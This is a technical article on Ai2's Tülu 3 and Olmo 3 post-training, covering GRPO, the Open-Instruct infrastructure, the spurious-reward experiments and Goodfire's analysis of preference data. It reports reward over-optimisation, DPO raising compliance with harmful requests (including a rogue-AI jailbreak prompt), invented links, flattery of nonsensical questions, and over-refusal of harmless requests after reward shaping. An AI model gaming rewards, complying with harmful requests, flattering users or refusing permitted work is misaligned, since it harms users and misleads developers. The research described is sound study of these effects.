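| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
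| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

The averages for the 405-billion-parameter model cover fewer benchmarks, so they are not comparable with the others. At the two smaller sizes, RLVR improved the skills it targeted by at most 3.3 points and hardly changed the average. The 405-billion model gained much more on MATH, 7.4 points, but nearly half of that gain restored what the model had lost when DPO lowered its score from 63.4. The largest model also trained only on MATH problems during RLVR, so its size is a less certain explanation for the larger gain.

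When Lambert and colleagues lowered the weight of the KL penalty, the models moved further from their starting point, and their average benchmark scores generally fell. This is over-optimisation, in which the model learns whatever earns reward on the training tasks while abilities that the program does not check get worse.

A year later, Ai2 dropped the KL penalty for its Olmo 3 models, and its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) reports no over-optimisation as a result. The wider range of tasks may have prevented it instead. In one experiment, training on IFEval-style prompts alone raised IFEval scores while AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on a mixture that also included maths, code and general chat raised IFEval scores about as much and kept AlpacaEval scores high.

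### From PPO to GRPO

PPO's value model takes up memory and needs training of its own. For the 405-billion model, Lambert and colleagues saved computing power by using a value model of only 8 billion parameters. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work and later used for its reasoning model R1, needs no value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others. Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the documentation for Open-Instruct's version, gives the formula as

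$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + 10^{-5}}.$$

Suppose the policy generates eight answers and two are correct, so the rewards are 10, 10 and six zeros. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33. Each correct answer has an advantage of 7.5 / 4.33, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −2.5 / 4.33, about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and GRPO raises or lowers the tokens' probabilities with the same kind of clipped update as PPO.

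If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a prompt, so the code skips it. Batches therefore shrink during training as the model gets all eight answers right on more prompts. The Olmo 3 version of the code replaces skipped prompts with others, which kept batches full and made the loss much steadier.

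Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of a reward's size, which causes problems when developers reward format. They often want a model to put its reasoning between set markers, and might add one point for doing so. If a model gives five wrong answers and only one has the right format, that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Its advantage is +2, the same as for a correct answer worth 10 among four failures. If the well-formatted wrong answer is 8,000 tokens long, GRPO makes long wrong answers more likely. Ai2 saw the length of answers to unsolved prompts fluctuate and training become unstable. By default, therefore, Open-Instruct gives no separate reward for format and rewards a correct answer only if its format is also right.

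On 12 February 2025, Ai2 released Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, and said that it beat the PPO-trained Tülu 3 in almost all evaluations. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* says that the 32-billion-parameter model was also trained with GRPO. GRPO beat PPO on OLMo 2 7B too, but Ai2 attributes this mostly to PPO's value model, which started as a general reward model, the option that had worked best for Tülu 3, instead of one trained to predict correct answers. So these comparisons are better evidence that GRPO is easier to set up well than that it is the stronger algorithm.

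Olmo 3 uses a modified GRPO that does not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to prompts that are very hard or very easy for the model. For example, with rewards of 1 and 0 and eight answers per prompt, a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only correct one and 1.00 if it is one of four. Without the division, the two values are 0.875 and 0.5.

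### How Open-Instruct runs the training

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers, which is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and updating the model's weights, which processes whole answers at once. Open-Instruct gives each step its own pool of GPUs. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models quickly, generates the answers. DeepSpeed, a library that splits training across many GPUs, updates the weights. Ray, a framework for distributed programs, connects the parts and restarts a vLLM engine if it crashes.

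The learner, which handles training, puts prompts in a queue. The vLLM engines take them, generate answers and return the answers through a second queue. Before each update, the code packs several short answers into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. According to Ai2, the version with packing trains twice as fast on simple tasks and up to ten times as fast on complex ones. It can reproduce Tülu 3.1 on eight GPUs, six for training and two for generation, while the older version needed 16.

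Since the two pools work at the same time, some answers come from slightly outdated weights. A limit on the queue keeps the answers from becoming too old. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of open-source reinforcement learning libraries, gives the limit as one training step by default and eight in Ai2's production runs.

New weights must also reach the vLLM engines. By default, the engines finish their current answers first, which leaves GPUs idle when one answer is much longer than the rest. Open-Instruct can instead send the weights during generation, so the beginning of an answer comes from an older model than the end. Hugging Face found that it sends each parameter separately, so for a moment some layers have new weights while others have old ones. The engines also keep a cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, computed with the old weights. *PipelineRL*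 (2025), the paper Ai2 took the technique from, notes that recomputing the cache would remove this mismatch but slow down generation. Ai2 keeps the old cache and reports no loss of accuracy.

Even with identical weights, vLLM and the training code compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Olmo 3* corrects for this by multiplying each token's update by

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{vLLM}}(t)},\; \rho\right).$$

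Truncated importance sampling corrects for differences between the token probabilities computed by the training code and by vLLM. If the training code gives a token a probability of 0.30 and vLLM gave it 0.25, vLLM generates that token too rarely, so its update is multiplied by the ratio 0.30/0.25, or 1.2. The cap $\rho$ prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating the batch.

Generation became the bottleneck once models wrote long chains of reasoning. For Tülu 3's 405-billion-parameter model, each step took about 550 seconds of generation and 1,500 seconds of training. Olmo 3's reasoning models write more than 10,000 tokens per answer on average, and a typical step took 1,000 seconds, including 125 seconds of training. The 32-billion-parameter model used 20 machines for generation and eight for training, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting.

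Ai2 measured its improvements in two-hour tests on two machines:

| Version of the code | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 code | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
| With better threading as well | 1,358 |
| With weight updates during generation as well | 2,949 |

Continuous batching gives an engine a new prompt as soon as one of its answers ends. Otherwise the engine would wait for the longest answer in the batch, wasting up to 54% of the computation at Olmo 3's answer lengths. Better threading lets each engine start and stop without waiting for the others. Together the changes made generation 3.3 times as fast. *Olmo 3* says that updates during generation can alone make it up to four times as fast, but in this test they made it 2.2 times as fast.

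A full training run also got faster. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 15 days to train with the first version of the code, and a repeat run with the newer version reached similar performance in six. A footnote gives slightly different figures, 14 days on nine machines and seven days on five, which means the first run used 3.6 times as much machine time.

### Open-Instruct among other libraries

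In March 2026, Hugging Face compared 16 libraries for this kind of training. Nearly all separate generation from training, and eight use Ray. Open-Instruct ranked sixth by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, with 3,611. ByteDance's verl ranked first with 19,673.

Two missing features limit who can use Open-Instruct for reinforcement learning. The first is expert parallelism, which matters for mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts"), and expert parallelism keeps different experts on different GPUs. Open-Instruct can load these models, but every pass gathers all the experts from all the GPUs, which cancels the savings. The second is LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA works in Open-Instruct for SFT and DPO, but its settings in the reinforcement learning code have no effect.

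The code was changing quickly at the time of the survey. In January 2026, Ai2 removed the PPO script, so repeating the last stage of Tülu 3 as Lambert and colleagues ran it requires an older version. Version 0.2.0, from 2 March, added environments in which a model acts over several turns, for example by running commands in an isolated container or playing Wordle. It also contained the beginnings of a GRPO module for OLMo-core, the framework Ai2 wrote to support larger models.

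The same release fixed a bug that shuffled a dataset twice. This could pair prompts with the wrong solutions and so give wrong rewards, without any error message. Developers might not notice the fault from training results either, because experiments with random rewards suggest that a model can sometimes improve even when its rewards are wrong.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, using GRPO with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers. The team included Lambert and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who had both worked on Tülu 3.

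Their explanation is that GRPO's clipping favours what a model already tends to do. With a clipping limit of 20%, updates can lower a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.72 before clipping stops them. The upper limit would be 1.08, which is above any possible probability, so clipping never stops an increase. For a token at 0.05, clipping can stop changes in both directions, at 0.04 and 0.06. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping limits only the decreases for likely tokens, so those tokens drift upwards.

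Spurious rewards, such as random ones, help if they reinforce good habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to more than 90%, and Shao and colleagues link this habit to better results. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from spurious rewards.

Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contamination, in which the model has seen the test problems in pretraining and later training only brings back remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates this switch from reasoning to memorised answers in particular layers of the network. However, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. They agree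 that clipping makes a model more certain of its outputs, but find that greater certainty alone does not improve results.

A third objection concerns the baseline scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models, and concluded that the papers understated them. *Spurious Rewards* is first on their list. A follow-up by the same authors, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, lends this some support. It found that placing irrelevant text in the prompt, without any training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that means percentage points, as in the original paper, the gain is almost as large as the one from training with random rewards.

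Whichever explanation is right, a gain on a Qwen model is weak evidence that a training method works. Ai2's documentation shows maths scores rising in an experimental run on Qwen 2.5 7B and in runs on OLMo 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 results are therefore more convincing.

Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 base model with random rewards to check whether it had successfully removed test problems from the model's training data. *Olmo 3* reports that benchmark scores stayed flat or fell, which Ai2 takes as evidence that the removal worked. The result is consistent with that, but OLMo 2 models had also often failed to gain from spurious rewards, so the new model may have lacked a useful behavior for the rewards to amplify.

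### Overfitting to familiar instructions

Checkable instructions raise a different problem, because the reward is correct but covers few kinds of request. Tülu 3 had scored less than half as high on unfamiliar constraints as on IFEval's. IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, tests for this weakness with constraints that IFEval does not contain. Ai2 used IFBench as an unseen test for Olmo 3 and took training prompts from the same project. Each prompt combines up to five constraints, and the model earns the reward only if it meets all of them.

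| Olmo 3 model | IFEval before RL | IFEval after RL | IFBench before RL | IFBench after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reasoning model | 75.9 | 88.2 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| 32B reasoning model, 750 steps | 82.3 | 89.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| 32B reasoning model, 2,300 steps | 82.3 | 93.8 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| 7B assistant | 82.0 | 85.8 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| 32B assistant | 87.3 | 88.8 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

Most of these models still score only slightly more than half as much on IFBench as on IFEval, or less. Qwen 3 8B has a similar gap, scoring 37.1 on IFBench and 87.4 on IFEval. But reinforcement learning also helped the models follow unfamiliar constraints. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gained about as much on IFBench as on IFEval, and the longer run of the 32-billion-parameter model added 20.5 points on IFBench but only 4.8 on IFEval, where there was little room to improve. Part of the improvement may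 come from the training data, since the prompts included IFBench's training constraints as well as IFEval's. IFBench's test constraints were new to the models, but the same project wrote them and IFBench's training constraints, and users' instructions may differ from both sets more than the sets differ from each other.

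## The OLMo models and research by others, 2024 to 2026

Tülu 3's post-training data is public, but Meta did not publish Llama 3.1's pretraining data. If a Tülu model answers a test question correctly or a certain jailbreak works on it, a researcher can look for the cause in the SFT and preference data, but not in the pretraining data. For its own OLMo models, Ai2 also publishes the pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher can trace a behaviour back through every stage of training, or change one stage and repeat the ones after it.

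### From OLMo to Olmo 3

Ai2 released its first OLMo assistants and OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, in 2024, training them with SFT and then DPO, as it had Tülu 2. OLMo 2 used the three stages of Tülu 3 with different settings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on these models, reports that SFT and DPO needed significantly higher learning rates than they had on Llama 3.1. Ai2 tuned the 32-billion-parameter model separately, after releasing the 7- and 13-billion ones. The 13-billion assistant came close to Qwen 2.5 14B and beat the smaller Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

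Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and three kinds of post-training:

- **Instruct** answers directly. Ai2 built it for chat and for calling external tools.
- **Think** writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer.
- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning straight to the 7-billion base model.

Ai2 calls the training data Dolci. It includes separate SFT, preference and reinforcement learning sets for Instruct and Think. For Think's SFT set, Ai2 took prompts from other open projects, filtered them heavily and had existing models write the reasoning.

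The preference data changed most. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of models. For Olmo 3 Think, the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. According to Lambert's post *Olmo 3*, a model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the quality of the better one. Two models of such different sizes provide a very consistent difference. Ai2 made some of the Instruct pairs the same way and others using a judge, and adjusted their lengths to encourage short answers.

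A researcher can trace a behaviour in Olmo to a Dolci answer that Qwen generated, but cannot find out why Qwen produced that answer, because Qwen's training data is not public.

Ai2 made RL-Zero for research. Experiments with reinforcement learning on Qwen base models had left unclear whether the models were learning to reason or recalling test problems. *Olmo 3* therefore provides RL-Zero prompts for maths, code, precise instructions and general chat, from which Ai2 removed overlaps with the pretraining data. Despite the name, the base model has already seen examples of what reinforcement learning will reward, because Ai2 deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of pretraining. Researchers can look these examples up in Olmo 3's training data, which they can't do for Qwen.

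When Ai2 wrote the paper, Open-Instruct was no longer needed for SFT, because OLMo-core, Ai2's pretraining framework, could also run it. DPO and reinforcement learning still depended on Open-Instruct because OLMo-core's support for them was incomplete.

### What each stage added to Olmo 3 Think

Ai2 published scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model after each stage. It also ran 14 models three times each to measure how much scores vary by chance. The last column gives the average standard deviation between runs.

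| Test | SFT | DPO | Olmo 3 (750 RL steps) | Olmo 3.1 (2,300 RL steps) | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 0.5 |
| OMEGA (maths) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 0.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 0.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 0.2 |
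| PopQA (rare facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 0.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | not given |

DPO accounts for 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained in coding, and for nearly all of the gain at 7 billion parameters. This is a stronger result than in the Tülu papers, where preference training mostly improved chat. Many open reasoning models skip DPO, and Lambert suspects that they lose a good deal by skipping it. Ai2 also found that reinforcement learning helps more after DPO than directly after SFT.

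Reinforcement learning contributed most of the gain on OMEGA. Olmo 3.1, from December 2025, is the result of continuing the same run for longer. This raised the reasoning scores again, but it also erased DPO's gain on AlpacaEval and left the PopQA score below the SFT model's. *Olmo 3* describes most scores outside maths, reasoning and instruction following as largely unchanged, although safety rose by almost 15 points.

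For comparison, the OLMo 2 assistant of the same size scores 4.6 on AIME 2024. Qwen 3 32B scores 80.8, about the same as Olmo 3.1, and still leads in coding (90.2) and logic puzzles (88.3). Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3.

Ai2 needed 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs to train and evaluate the first 32-billion-parameter Think model, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took nine of those days. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about $226,000 at the same price, and used three times as much computing time as the whole search for an SFT learning rate. Ai2 ended this training for lack of computing power while scores were still rising. These figures exclude the development of the recipe on smaller models, where evaluation alone used 10 to 20% of the budget.

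### Predicting what preference data teaches

The most detailed outside study of this data comes from Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of neural networks. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could predict from a preference dataset, before training, what a model would learn from it.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 2.15 million examples in Dolci Instruct's SFT set. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Features often correspond to something recognisable, such as refusals or bold text. The researchers grouped related features into concepts and ran Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs through the model.

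For each pair $i$ and concept $m$, a feature counts as +1 if it is clearly active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over the concept's features is $u_{i,m}$. The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. For each group $B_k$ they computed

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k}(u_{i,m}).$$

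Suppose the refusal concept averages −0.30 among pairs about violent fiction and −0.05 among all others. Then $\Delta$ is −0.25, which suggests DPO will make the model refuse less often on this subject. Subtracting the second average removes effects common to the whole dataset. For example, if chosen answers are generally longer, they will activate more features of every kind.

Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation between concepts in the measured changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second method compares the chosen and rejected answers to a given type of prompt. Its $R^2$ was lower, at 0.58, probably because many types of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data.

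The first figure is impressive, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts answers to other kinds of request. The figure measures shifts in features, so a developer would still have to train the model to find out how many points it loses on a safety benchmark.

### The rise in harmful compliance

The method flagged many pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one whose prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics, where the model plays a rogue AI and is asked to find a dealer for an unnamed substance. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

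To find such pairs automatically, the researchers calculated a "refusal direction", the difference between the SFT model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. An answer's refusal score, $s$, measures how far its activations point in this direction. The researchers then tried several changes to the training, and two worked well.

Filtering removes the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's refusal score exceeds the chosen one's by the most. Reward shaping keeps every pair and adds a term to the DPO loss:

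$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_\theta(y_c) - d_\theta(y_r)) + \lambda\,(s_c - s_r)\big), \qquad \lambda < 0.$$

At the start of training the first term is zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\lambda = -2$, a pair whose chosen answer scores one unit lower on refusal than the rejected one has an added term of +2. This has the same effect on the loss as if the model had already mostly learned the pair, so the pair's weight falls to 0.12. If the chosen answer instead scores one unit higher on refusal, the added term is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns about seven times as much from the second pair.

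Bhalla and colleagues tried this on four models. They trained three on Dolci and the fourth, Tülu 3 70B, on Tülu 3's own preference data. Accuracy is the average over 17 tests of reasoning, maths and knowledge.

| Model | Measure (%) | SFT | Ordinary DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs removed | DPO, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
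| | Accuracy | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| | Accuracy | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| | Accuracy | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Harmful answers | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
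| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |
| | Accuracy | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

Ordinary DPO made every model more compliant in general. It raised the share of harmful answers, though only slightly for Olmo 3 7B, and stopped the models from refusing about a tenth of harmless requests.

Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which reduced harmful answers the most. However, three of the four models then refused more harmless requests than before DPO. Filtering looks like the better compromise because it reduced harmful answers to the SFT level or below, lowered accuracy by at most one point, and kept much of the improvement on harmless requests. The table shows the best of several settings for the two smaller models, which slightly inflates their results. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers tried only one setting of each method, and both methods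 still worked.

The study doesn't establish how the bad pairs got into the data, but the way Ai2 built the data may explain it. GPT-4o did not rate answers for safety for Tülu 3, so an answer could win by complying with a harmful prompt. When the larger of two models' answer is automatically chosen, nobody checks whether that model should have refused.

These results describe the models after DPO, and the DPO versions are Goodfire's reproductions of Ai2's. The finished Olmo 3 assistants also went through reinforcement learning, which may have changed their behaviour again. DPO did not lower safety in Olmo 3 Think, which has its own preference data. But *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a separate Goodfire study, found the same problem with a different dataset. OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO, and removing the examples that the researchers' probes had flagged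 significantly reduced this.

### Behaviours that filtering did not fix

The second method, which starts from types of prompt, found stranger lessons in Dolci. One group of pairs consists of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers write the scene and the rejected ones decline. Bhalla and colleagues measured four such behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 prompts for each:

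| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best attempt to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links on sensitive topics (count) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description (share of prompts) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Features of the fan-fiction genre (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

Only the reduction in invented links is statistically reliable. It was small even though the researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links, so most of the behavior must have come from somewhere else. For the fan fiction, they found a likely source in the SFT data, which contains a much larger group of similar stories. DPO can strengthen a behavior the model already has even when no preference pair shows it directly.

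They had more success when they planted a fault themselves. After they rewrote about 5% of the training data to mention goblins, about half of the model's answers did too, and all four methods they tried substantially reduced that share. This confirms that the methods can work, but a planted word is much easier to isolate than a habit such as flattery. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results because it is building the techniques into Silico, a product it sells to model developers.

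Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main contributors, told Ai2 that thanks to the open pipeline "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Most of this work, though, depended mainly on the post-training data. The prediction test and the work on the four narrow behaviours used Llama 3.1 8B, whose pretraining data is closed. OLMo's full openness would matter for the next step, finding where the base model learned a habit that DPO then strengthened.

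### Tracing and detecting training data

Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech took that step for social reasoning, the ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and moral choices. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes their use of influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected a model's answer to a test question. Adding up the estimates shows which kinds of text contributed most. The method requires the training documents, so nobody outside Meta could do the same for Llama.

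Other researchers use the releases to study whether one can tell from a finished model what data it was trained on, which matters in disputes over copyright and contaminated benchmarks. Testing this requires a model whose training data is known. *WildTrace* (2026) trains Olmo 3 7B on the Dolci Instruct sets, starting DPO from Ai2's published SFT model and GRPO from its published DPO model. It counts a GRPO prompt as training data only if the model's answers to it earned different rewards, since other prompts leave the model unchanged.

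*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares an OLMo 2 model with a control and repeats Ai2's post-training with one fixed version of Open-Instruct. By default, that version averaged the loss over the answer tokens in each small batch. Ai2's run for OLMo 2 1B instead used a sum, the correction that Lambert and colleagues had introduced for Tülu 3. Both the run's public log and the command in Open-Instruct's documentation show this. The researchers used the average for both models, so their comparison is fair, but neither model exactly reproduces Ai2's. Anyone else who ran the public code with its defaults would have departed from Ai2's recipe in the same way.

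### Ai2's releases in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Ai2 began a week of four releases. The first was Olmicro, five small language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share one architecture and training recipe. Ai2 saved checkpoints throughout training so researchers can see when an ability appears and how that depends on a model's size. These experiments cost far less on small models than on a model with 32 billion parameters.

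The second release to continue the Tülu name, DR Tulu 2, is a research agent with 4 billion parameters that searches, reads and writes up an answer over many rounds. Ai2 released its code with *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, in a repository separate from Open-Instruct. Like its predecessor, DR Tulu, it is trained with reinforcement learning, but during training it searches pages that Ai2 has collected in advance and serves from its own machines, rather than the live web.

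Search had been the bottleneck for such agents. One attempt at a research question can involve more than 100 searches, and a training run about 10 million. In Ai2's comparison, search fees were $4,548 on the live web and $17.52 in the simulation, and the average wait per attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. Ai2 could therefore allow the agent up to 150 tool calls per question, while some earlier open agents had trained with only 10.

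The agent also works on the real web. It beat the best earlier open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, by 9.7 points on average over ten benchmarks and came first among open agents on nine of them. Training on as few as 100 questions improved an agent's results on a new kind of research task.
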